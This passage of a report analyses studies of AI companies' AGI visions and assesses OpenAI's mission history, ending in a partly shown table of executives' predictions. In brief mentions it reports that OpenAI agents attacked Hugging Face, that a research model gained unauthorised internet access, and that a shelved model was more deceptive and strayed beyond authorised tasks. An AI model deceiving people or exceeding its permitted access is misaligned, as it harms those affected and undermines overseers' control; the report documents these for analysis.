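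The network examined the companies' interests more carefully than those of its own side. Kersting prefers a method close to his own research and OpenAI needs capital, but neither interest makes their claims wrong. The network also cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a success for the combined approach. NESC calls it deep learning, which is more usual, although AlphaFold's designers built in a good deal of biological knowledge.

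A more basic problem is that the network says current systems are still far from AGI, but also says that AGI has no accepted definition and that no test could confirm its arrival. Without a definition or a test, nobody can measure that distance. The claim is a forecast, and it needs reasons as much as Altman's forecasts do.

A government can prepare for AGI without believing it will come soon. Keeping skilled evaluators and an emergency plan costs little and would be useful even if progress slowed. Large public investments in computing are harder to justify because they could be wasted or could entrench one kind of AI. Before spending on that scale, a government would need to replace the word AGI with particular abilities, such as doing a month of office work unsupervised, and decide what it would do when AI reached each one.

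## What have studies of the AI developers' visions found?

Plattform Lernende Systeme used a single table to compare what different groups gain from the term AGI. Other researchers have examined the visions at greater length, usually by reading a few texts closely. They explain well how writers make a future seem certain and whom that future would suit, but they have much less evidence about whether it is likely.

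### Four moves in two essays

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words). Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text's wording, structure and omissions support somebody's authority, and found that the two essays share four rhetorical operations.

Barkett uses the term "self-exemption" for when a writer distances himself from a fault and then commits it. For example, Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and then predicts a doubled human lifespan and cures for most mental illness. Barkett considers ordinary hedging different because it narrows the claims that follow.

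Teleological naturalisation means presenting a series of choices as the natural course of history. Altman presents an Intelligence Age as the natural successor to the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. He also sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the companies that chose to pursue it and the investors who funded it.

In a qualified acknowledgment, the writer admits a problem and immediately makes it look manageable. For example, Altman accepts that AI will change jobs, but says he does not fear that people will run out of things to do, and adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

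Implicit indispensability means making a company seem necessary without mentioning its business. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or obligations to investors, and Barkett found Anthropic's name only twice in Amodei's essay. The word "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company. Readers who accept the imagined future also accept that somebody has to build it, and both authors run companies that are trying to build it.

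This last finding is the most convincing, because anyone can check that the investors are missing. The others depend more on interpretation. A critic can accuse an executive who ignores risks of hype, and one who discusses them of absorbing them into an optimistic story, so it is unclear what Altman or Amodei could have written to avoid both criticisms. Barkett's test is whether an admission limits the claims that follow. Amodei's discussion of how slowly cells and clinical trials proceed seems to pass, because it is his reason for predicting a decade of rapid progress rather than a week. Barkett thinks the discussion mainly makes the optimism look calculated, but it could do that and also limit Amodei's claims.

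Barkett also argues that the pattern must come partly from the position the companies are in, because two rivals with such different personalities would have written less similar essays if it were only a matter of style. Two texts are weak evidence for this. Some of their similarity comes from how they were selected, since both are hopeful pieces that chief executives wrote for the general public within the same few weeks. Barkett concedes that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the similarity, and that there was no comparable company to test the idea on. Amodei's later writing fits the pattern less well, since in 2026 he named AI companies as a danger.

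Barkett accepts that the essays are sensible business communication, which keeps a company's valuation up and regulators calm, but considers this explanation incomplete. By writing them, executives also help to create the role of steward of humanity's future, which they then fill. On this view, disclosure rules would not be enough. The argument may be true, but it is hard to test, because an executive who only wanted to reassure investors might publish the same essay.

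The study has no data on readers either. Barkett says plainly that it covers the attempt to establish a vision and not its success.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected a far larger sample of 454 documents, all from OpenAI and dated December 2015 to July 2025. They counted key terms and read some of the texts closely. Only 16 of the 424 web articles contained the word "ethics" or a related word, and most used it once in passing. In 2024 alone, "safe" and related words appeared 687 times. The phrase about benefiting humanity, the core of OpenAI's mission, never appeared more than 18 times in a year.

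Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI talks about safety and risk without using the vocabulary of academic ethics. Their word counts support this, but a company can write about privacy or fairness without the word "ethics". The counts are also yearly totals, so they may have risen partly because OpenAI published more. Some words also have two meanings. "Policy" peaked at 143 uses in 2017, probably because OpenAI was then writing a lot about reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its actions.

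### Promises too distant to check

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) introduces the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation that are too far in the future to check now. Deep hype can last much longer than ordinary hype because there is no set time at which people would be disappointed.

According to Belsunces Gonçalves, nine uncertainties keep the hype about AGI going. Four are "constitutive", meaning they belong to the idea of AGI itself, and five are "consequential", meaning they concern its effects on the world.

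| Uncertainty | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive: conceptual | What "general" means | Researchers disagree about how much generality is even desirable |
| Constitutive: application | What people would use AGI for | Hassabis mentions curing diseases, new energy sources and colonising the galaxy |
| Constitutive: temporal | When it will arrive | Executives' dates range from 2026 to 2030 or later |
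| Constitutive: value | How it will make money | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns $100 billion in profits |
| Consequential: governance | Who should control it | Altman asked the US Senate for rules, while the investor Marc Andreessen opposes them |
| Consequential: economic | Who gains and who loses | Altman expects many goods to become far cheaper, while others expect more inequality |
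| Consequential: geopolitical | Whether it would let one country dominate | Supporters justify Stargate, a $500 billion computing project, by competition between states |
| Consequential: existential | Whether it would save or destroy humanity | Some expect people to upload their minds, others expect extinction |
| Consequential: ethical | What sacrifices a better future justifies | Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" |

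The uncertainties help people raise money. If nobody knows what a product will do, each investor can imagine a different use for it. An uncertain date lets a company describe AGI as close enough to need capital and light regulation now, but too distant for anyone to hold the company to account. Venture capitalists have good reason to like such promises because most of their returns come from a few very large successes. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for any private technology start-up.

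Several of the paper's examples have dates, however. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and Hassabis has named 2030. The charge of deep hype still partly applies to such predictions. Legg's forecast has a date and a probability, so it could count towards a scored record, but only once people had agreed on a definition of AGI. Amodei's 2026 and Altman's "few thousand days" are harder to score, because both men added that it might take longer. These predictions are easier to check than a promise of eventual abundance, but harder to check than a forecast about a specific task in a specific year.

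Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that the shifting dates often reflect funding cycles and competition, but offers no data to support this. Many of the dates come from different people, so the shifts may instead reflect disagreement among them.

The paper is mainly theoretical. Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing the statements and used ChatGPT to find some of the material. The paper also wrongly places Altman's Senate testimony before the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The letter came out almost two months before the testimony.

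A more serious problem is the paper's statement that AGI "is not technically feasible", though it elsewhere calls AGI's feasibility controversial. If the statement means only that nobody could build AGI in 2025, it doesn't count against a promise about 2030. If it means that nobody ever will, it is harder to check than Legg's claim because it has no deadline.

### AGI as a trump card

In 2025, the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation critical of large technology companies, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that could solve every problem would deserve priority over any other use of money.

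Its best example is Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who dismissed worries about datacenters' effect on the climate. He argued that people are not organized to solve climate change together, so AI has a better chance of solving it. The institute objects that this treats climate change as a problem that only needs an invention, and leaves out political will, international agreements and money to rehouse people. Companies that offered technical fixes in the past at least had to explain how the fixes would work.

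The institute thinks this way of talking benefits the few companies that already own the data and computing power, and gives governments an excuse to wait. The losers include people whose knowledge comes from doing the job, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI. The institute adds that warnings of extinction help the industry in much the same way as promises of abundance, since both make AI look extremely powerful.

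The demand for an explanation is the strongest part of this critique. Even if AGI arrived next year, somebody would still have to explain how it would get governments to agree on cutting emissions. The critique is weaker where the institute makes its own claims about the technology. It endorses the view that AI "cannot, in fact, create" and can only rework what people have made, which is hard to reconcile with the original mathematics that models have since done. It also reports that 84 per cent of respondents to the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI. That is informed opinion, but it is a forecast, as are the developers' claims.

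### Critics have visions too

The AI Now Institute looked for the interests behind other people's visions. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, put the same questions to enthusiasts and critics. They chose one text from each of three camps:

- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments stop it.
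- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by Andreessen, who wants to develop technology as fast as possible.
- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm that AI already does, especially to marginalised people.

For each text, researchers asked what future the writer wants, who would gain or lose, what part science plays, and how much people can still change. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen trusts markets to produce abundance and sees regulators as an obstacle. DAIR wants the communities that a technology affects to help design it and to be free to refuse it.

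Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic, even DAIR, which explicitly rejects the idea that technology develops by itself. Each writer presents the future as settled unless people adopt that writer's remedy.

The three texts share a short list of remedies. This finding is useful because readers who look for the pattern only in the industry's writing would miss it in the critics'. But "deterministic" is the wrong word for the texts. A doctor who says that an infection will kill an untreated patient is not a fatalist, and MIRI would have no reason to ask for an off switch if it thought nobody could use one.

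Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer what they call pragmatic governance, in which officials run small trials, record the harm AI does and adjust the rules. They compare this to nuclear safety, where American regulators revised their requirements after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But they admit that an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to revise the rules afterwards, and they decline to settle whether the comparison holds, although their proposal depends on it. They also acknowledge that three manifestos do not represent every position and that their study cannot show how such ideas reach policymakers.

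### What 81 papers on existential risk leave out

In the most systematic of these studies, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI, not the developers' own statements. Existential risk here means the danger that AI escapes human control with catastrophic results for humanity. All three researchers have worked at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the home of vision assessment, and Bareis co-wrote the earlier article on technology hypes.

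On 27 September 2024, the three researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of scholarly literature, and found 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, read the remaining 188 abstracts and kept 110 papers. After reading these in full, they dropped 29 that did not meet the criteria, which left 81. At least two of the researchers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

They chose a hermeneutic approach because they consider these futures too open to reduce even to a few scenarios. They looked for the assumptions that make each future seem plausible and for what the writers had left out.

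The researchers first asked how the papers define AI and connect it with risk. Many papers compare machines with people and measure progress by performance in games and on benchmarks. A considerable share define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire them. The discussion then often shifts from AI to AGI, which the papers define poorly. A few writers avoid definitions and start from what AI might harm, such as the right to life or property.

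Bareis and colleagues next asked how the papers deal with time and probability, and found that calculations were very common. Leonard Dung argues that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100, and Alexey Turchin puts the chance of AGI within a few years at 5 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures give an impression of objectivity that the evidence doesn't justify, and turn authors into "experts". They prefer the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that shortages of resources and the laws of physics will slow any rapid growth in machine intelligence.

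Last, they asked what the imagined futures depend on. Almost none of the papers discusses money, chips, energy, ownership or politics. The papers describe AI becoming more capable as if its development didn't depend on any of these.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", a historian's term for problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize.

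The finding about missing conditions is valuable because a forecast of superintelligence by a certain year needs some account of who will pay for the computers and where the electricity will come from. That account could also make the forecast more alarming, because heavy investment and competition speed up development.

The complaint about numbers is only partly right. An unsupported probability is falsely precise, but forecasters can score it later, which they can't do with the word "speculative". Consciousness is also less important than the review suggests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be conscious to do so, and some of the reviewed papers define dangerous AI purely by what it can do.

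The conclusion about plausibility goes too far. Weak arguments in 81 papers do not make a danger implausible if there are better arguments elsewhere, and the search left out preprints and the developers' own reports, where much technical work on AI safety appears. Bareis and colleagues admit that the two databases do not cover every publication or scientific view, though their concern is mainly about missing critics. Their search also ended before most of the evidence about AI agents existed.

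### A checklist for warnings, and for sceptics

The review ends with a checklist for people who have to judge a warning about AI. The middle column below gives its main questions in simpler words. Bareis and colleagues wrote them only for claims about existential risk, so the right-hand column adapts them to sceptics' claims.

| Subject | Questions about a warning | Questions about a sceptic's claim |
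|---|---|---|
| Measuring AI | Does the evidence of progress come from games and benchmarks? Does the writer treat machines like people, and with what metaphors? | Does the evidence of a limit come from a few odd failures? Does the writer assume that only a humanlike mind could be dangerous? |
| Defining AGI | Does the definition rely on speculative qualities such as consciousness? Does the subject change from AI to AGI? What would prove that AGI had arrived or that people had lost control? Is more computing power supposed to be enough? | What exactly will AI never do? What result would prove the writer wrong? |
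| Speed and probability | Does the writer expect steady, exponential or uncertain growth? Does the writer calculate the risk? Do the tone and imagery suggest a sudden break? | Why should progress slow down? Is there any reasoning behind "decades away"? Do words like "hype" replace an argument? |
| Conditions | Does the writer consider money, materials, politics, ownership and regulation, or argue only from a theory? | Does the writer consider how investment and competition could speed AI up? |
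| The speaker | Does the writer or the writer's organisation have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI? | Does the writer have such an interest in playing AI down? |

The questions work well for assessing both the developers' visions and critiques of them. The AI Now Institute does not say what a machine would have to produce to count as creating something, and Belsunces Gonçalves does not name a result that would show AGI to be feasible. However, like the criteria in the ITAS guide, the questions are not weighted.

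The question about the speaker is the easiest to answer but also the easiest to misuse, because a speaker's commercial interest does not show whether a view is right. Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta when he dismissed many predictions about AI's future abilities as speculative. Meta could gain from that view if it kept regulators away, just as OpenAI could gain from the opposite view if it attracted investors.

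### Does it matter who benefits?

Most of these studies share this weakness. They show that a claim is useful to the person making it, but a useful claim can still be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms, for example, benefit from fear of fire, even though fire is a real danger.

A little probability shows what an interest does prove. Suppose a reader thinks that there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's claim is true, which is odds of 1 to 4. After hearing the company make the claim, the reader should multiply those odds by this ratio:

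chance that the company would say it if it were true / chance that the company would say it if it were false

If the company would make the claim 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate should stay at 20 per cent. If the company would make it 90 per cent of the time when true but only 45 per cent when false, the ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 4, and the probability rises to about 33 per cent. A strong interest in making the claim pushes the ratio towards 1, the point at which the claim provides no evidence. The claim would lower the probability below 20 per cent only if the company were more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true.

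When a speaker has a stake in the matter, the right response is therefore to ignore the speaker's authority and look for other evidence, such as test results from outsiders.

Barkett gives the best reply to this objection, writing that "the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong" but that their visions cannot replace a wider debate about which future people want. Even a correct forecast gives a chief executive no right to make that choice for others. Bareis and colleagues add that speculation about AI affects policy now, and that attention given to one future is not available for another. They recommend starting from well-supported premises, partly because those are harder for interested parties to manipulate.

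This is a good defence of studying power and attention, but it does not cover the claims that AGI is infeasible, that AI cannot create or that the worries are merely wishful. Those claims are about technology, so the researchers who make them need technical evidence, as the developers do.

### Do warnings distract people from present harm?

The argument about attention also needs evidence, because it assumes that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI already does. The editors of *Nature* took this view in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that they called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and wanted discussion of "actual risks" instead.

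In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke down the argument that warnings about existential risk from AI are a distraction. Critics say that the warnings increase investment, let executives dominate policy debates, shift public discussion to the future and lead politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it had happened, whether the warnings had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

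The studies found most of the claims unsupported. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The studies did accept that there could be some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

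Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the checklist's question about interests applies here too, although readers can check the examples themselves. A bigger limitation is that the examples show that politicians still dealt with present harm, but not how much more they might have done without the warnings.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes the public less concerned about present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but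 did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants considered such present harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests and did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

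These experiments provide some of the evidence about readers that the close readings lack, although five headlines are far less exposure than years of speeches and essays. The participants were also not asked to allocate budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to compare how funders and regulators divided their money and staff before and after the warnings became prominent.

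## What does a vision assessment of OpenAI's mission show?

OpenAI's mission appears in contracts, tax forms and lawsuits, so its effects are easier to trace than those of an essay. The history below draws on documents and news reports. The judgements after it, about the four functions and five criteria of the ITAS guide, are this report's own illustration of the method, not any institute's findings.

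### The mission from 2015 to 2026

In December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a non-profit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs, Altman and Musk, and other funders committed $1 billion. The founders did not use the term AGI. They wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, there should be a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

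The wording of OpenAI's mission has changed over the years. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the company's announcement the same day, says AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The announcement on OpenAI's website still carries the 2015 date but now lacks the word "safely". When OpenAI had 60 staff, its website gave the mission as building safe AGI and spreading the benefits as widely and evenly as possible.

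The Charter followed in 2018 and defines AGI by economically valuable work. OpenAI also accepts a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity in it, and makes the unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

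By 2019 the founders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing. OpenAI (2019) created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. All investors and employees signed papers accepting that the Charter came before their financial interests. When Microsoft invested that summer, Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would license technology to pay for building AGI, unless a licence was contrary to the mission.

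On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board used its power to dismiss Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft. In their letter, they complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Altman returned within five days and most of the board left. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety.

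OpenAI next planned to free the business from the non-profit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there. In October it removed the profit caps and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, then worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025).

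The attorneys general allowed this on several conditions. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. Control depends mainly on who appoints the directors, so Fortune (2026) was describing ownership when it wrote that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control".

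Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued over its change from charity to business. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) stresses that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped. Musk called the outcome a technicality and announced an appeal.

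### Translation: one mission, opposite policies

In 2015 OpenAI's leaders described the problem as self-interest and proposed an institution that did not need to make money. Four years later they saw the problem as the price of computing and chose to raise money from investors. In April 2026 their concern was that a handful of companies might control superintelligence. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, proposed to prevent this by putting general AI into as many hands as possible. He also said that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power, despite relatively small revenue, because it believed in "universal prosperity".

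OpenAI's leaders have used much the same aim to justify both avoiding investors and seeking them. This does not prove bad faith, because AI research turned out to need far more computing than the founders expected. But a mission that fits opposite policies is little help in choosing between them, so anyone predicting what OpenAI will do should also look at its costs and contracts.

### Communication: who gets to interpret it

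The mission is vague enough for opposing sides to appeal to it. In 2023 the board and the employees both claimed to be protecting it. At the trial, Musk's side said that OpenAI had abandoned a shared charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came without conditions and that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). OpenAI also opens its June 2026 public policy agenda with the mission, and so presents its proposals to lawmakers as ways of helping humanity.

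Humanity is the intended beneficiary of OpenAI's mission, but it has no seat on the board and no standing in court. The two attorneys general came closest to speaking for it, but they represent only the public of two American states.

### Coordination: the AGI clause

OpenAI's mission most clearly affected other people's conduct through the company's agreements with Microsoft. For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how this term changed.

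| Agreement | What depended on AGI | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft could commercialise only "pre-AGI" technology | OpenAI would decide |
| 2023, as reported in 2024 | The same limit | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit, the most that the earliest investors could receive |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and its rights to secret research methods, which would end in 2030 at the latest | OpenAI would declare AGI and a panel of independent experts would verify it |
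| April 2026 | Nothing: the payments run to 2030 and the licence to 2032 in any case | Nobody needs to know |

A contract needs a condition that accountants or judges can check, and the $100 billion test provides one where the Charter's definition does not. But the test measures how much a system earns, not what it can do or whom it benefits. A system that cured diseases at cost would fail it, even though a very profitable advertising business might pass.

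The clause gave both companies reasons to care about how AGI was defined. Before 2025, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). The April 2026 amendment made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). This suits two businesses that want predictable income, and it removes a commercial motive to announce AGI. It also means that achieving AGI, the central event in OpenAI's mission, no longer changes what OpenAI owes its biggest partner.

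### Activation: a reason to join

OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that they hoped its goal and structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field". This appeal helped the new laboratory recruit from much richer companies. Staff later received shares as well, and when they threatened to leave in 2023, they were waiting for a sale of those shares that would value OpenAI at about $86 billion. No one can separate their loyalty to the mission from their loyalty to Altman or their interest in the sale.

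People who object to OpenAI's course feel the pressure too. They tend to argue that they would serve the mission better, as Musk does in his lawsuit, and seldom say it is the wrong mission.

### Did the mission guide OpenAI in 2026?

The test for a speaker's claims also applies to conduct. An action is evidence that the mission guides OpenAI only if OpenAI would have been less likely to take that action without the mission.

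OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

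In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people authorised. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

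These decisions delayed OpenAI in a close race, so they are some evidence that the mission guides the company. The evidence is weak because the delay was short, and a company with no mission would also hesitate to sell a model that deceives its customers, especially two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A decision to hold back a model that was safe for its buyers but dangerous to other people would be stronger evidence. Minutes showing that directors set profit aside, as the attorneys general require, would also help.

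The dismissals are harder to interpret. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

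Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while making AI safer. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without knowing which rule the researchers broke and what they told METR. The dismissals are awkward for OpenAI because it had promised only weeks earlier to give outside evaluators lasting access. Even if the dismissals were justified, OpenAI would have to make clear to its remaining staff what they may tell an evaluator, or that access would be less useful.

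OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) listed three parts of the company's structure that it said would keep its incentives aligned with a good outcome: the promise to help a rival, the cap on profits and the non-profit's control. OpenAI has since removed the cap, and the non-profit kept its control only after the attorneys general intervened.

The promise is still in the Charter, though Altman left it out of the 2026 principles. Instead, he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems "before proceeding further". This could cover more situations than the old promise, but it doesn't specify when OpenAI would have to act or commit it to any particular action.

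OpenAI has not announced that any rival has met the old condition, and it probably never will, because OpenAI itself judges whether the rival shares its values, how close the rival is, and whether OpenAI would get there first. Antitrust law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from cooperating even where cooperation is clearly beneficial. His list of possible concerns includes limits on output and the division of markets, and a promise to stop competing could look like either. The promise was a serious attempt to address racing, but OpenAI never turned it into an agreement that a rival could rely on.

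### Five criteria

The mission does poorly on **sustainability**. Neither the Charter nor the 2026 principles mention the environment, and Altman uses the goal of prosperity to justify building datacenters around the world. As part of the 2025 agreement, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The best reply is that AI might speed up research on clean energy, and that avoiding a catastrophe is also a duty to future generations. An assessor would still need a life-cycle assessment of the datacenters to know how much they harm the environment in the meantime.

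**Democracy.** No electorate chose AGI as a goal, and OpenAI decided for itself what would benefit everyone. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the promise of AGI displaces democratic oversight by presenting private companies as the proper stewards of humanity's future. OpenAI is partly an exception because its founders set it up as a charity, which allowed two elected attorneys general to demand changes that they could not have demanded from an ordinary start-up. Altman now writes that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not be "just made by AI labs". The mission therefore fails this criterion in how its goals were chosen, but it does better than most corporate missions at holding a company to its goals.

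**Plurality.** A mission to make AGI beneficial leaves out the future in which people decide against AGI. The only alternative in the Charter is that someone else builds it. OpenAI has sometimes asked for other views. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help set rules for AI, but it kept the decision about how to use the results. A defender could say that a vague mission leaves room for many futures, and since November 2026 Altman and Brockman have accepted one in which nobody builds superintelligence. This does widen the vision, although it came eleven years after OpenAI's founding.

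The two halves of the mission differ in plausibility. AGI by the Charter's definition is much more plausible than it was in 2018, because AI agents now do long and valuable tasks on their own. The claim that it will benefit all of humanity is weaker. Read literally, the claim would be false if even one person were left worse off. If it means only that most people gain, it depends on some way of sharing the proceeds.

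The profit cap was one such mechanism, and replacing it changed how much the non-profit stands to receive. Suppose the caps of all investors and employees add up to C, and the business eventually pays out a total of V. Under the old structure, the non-profit gets V − C once V is larger than C. With 26 per cent of the shares, it gets 0.26V. The old structure gives the non-profit more when V is greater than C/0.74.

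If C is $100 billion, the reported limit for the earliest investors alone, the non-profit gets the same amount under both arrangements when the business pays out about $135 billion. If the business paid out $100 billion, the non-profit would get nothing under the caps and $26 billion under the new arrangement. At $1 trillion, it would get $900 billion under the caps and $260 billion under the new arrangement. So the new arrangement is better for the non-profit if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse if AGI is as valuable as OpenAI expects.

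The example leaves out later investors' caps, which would raise C, and the Foundation's right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The strongest defence of the change is that investors might not have funded AGI at all under the old terms. Even so, OpenAI weakened its clearest plan for sharing the proceeds in the case its mission is about.

**Connection to the present.** The mission does best on this criterion. It has affected what employees sign, what Microsoft may sell and what directors may consider. However, some of these links no longer hold, most importantly the AGI clause. Fortune also found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and finally removed every reference to safety. This is weaker evidence against the mission than it seems, because the Charter's one-sentence mission never contained the word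 "safe", and the promise to build safe AGI is in the sentence after it.

### What a reading of the mission would miss

The vague phrases in OpenAI's mission, "AGI" and "all of humanity", did little by themselves to constrain the company. "AGI" mattered legally while it was a condition in Microsoft's contract, and "all of humanity" gives no particular person a right to complain. Someone who studied only the mission's wording would probably spend most of their time on these two phrases.

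The most effective word was "non-profit", which is in the first sentence of the 2015 announcement but not in the mission. Because OpenAI was founded as a non-profit, the attorneys general had a charity to protect and Musk had a basis for his lawsuit. If the founders had written the same mission for an ordinary company, OpenAI could have dropped it at any time.

The wording also does not show how weak a legal power may be in practice. In 2023 the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in the mission's name, but he returned within a week because the staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The conditions of 2025 give the Foundation's safety committee a similar power over models, which it has not yet had to use against the wishes of the whole company.

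## Which of the developers' predictions have come true?

Nobody can score OpenAI's mission because it has no deadline, but the people who run the AI companies have also made predictions with dates, and several of those dates have passed.

The ten predictions in the table below come from the heads of six developers. Each has a named speaker and a date, and concerns something outsiders can at least partly observe. They were chosen to cover research, programming, medicine and jobs. Because famous predictions tend to be bold, the table can show which subjects the speakers judged well, but not what share of all their predictions came true.

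| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | At the end of 2025 AI still failed at long tasks that ordinary professionals manage alone | Not fulfilled |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer | AI outdoes experts in some fields, but not in most | Too vague |
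| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | Programmers took up agents quickly, but most companies changed little | Partly fulfilled |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta and others will probably have an AI in 2025 that works like a mid-level engineer | AI wrote a lot of code, but people still had to plan and check long projects | Partly fulfilled |
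| Hassabis, January 2025 | Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs, plans to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year | A year later he moved the date to the end of 2026 | Not fulfilled |
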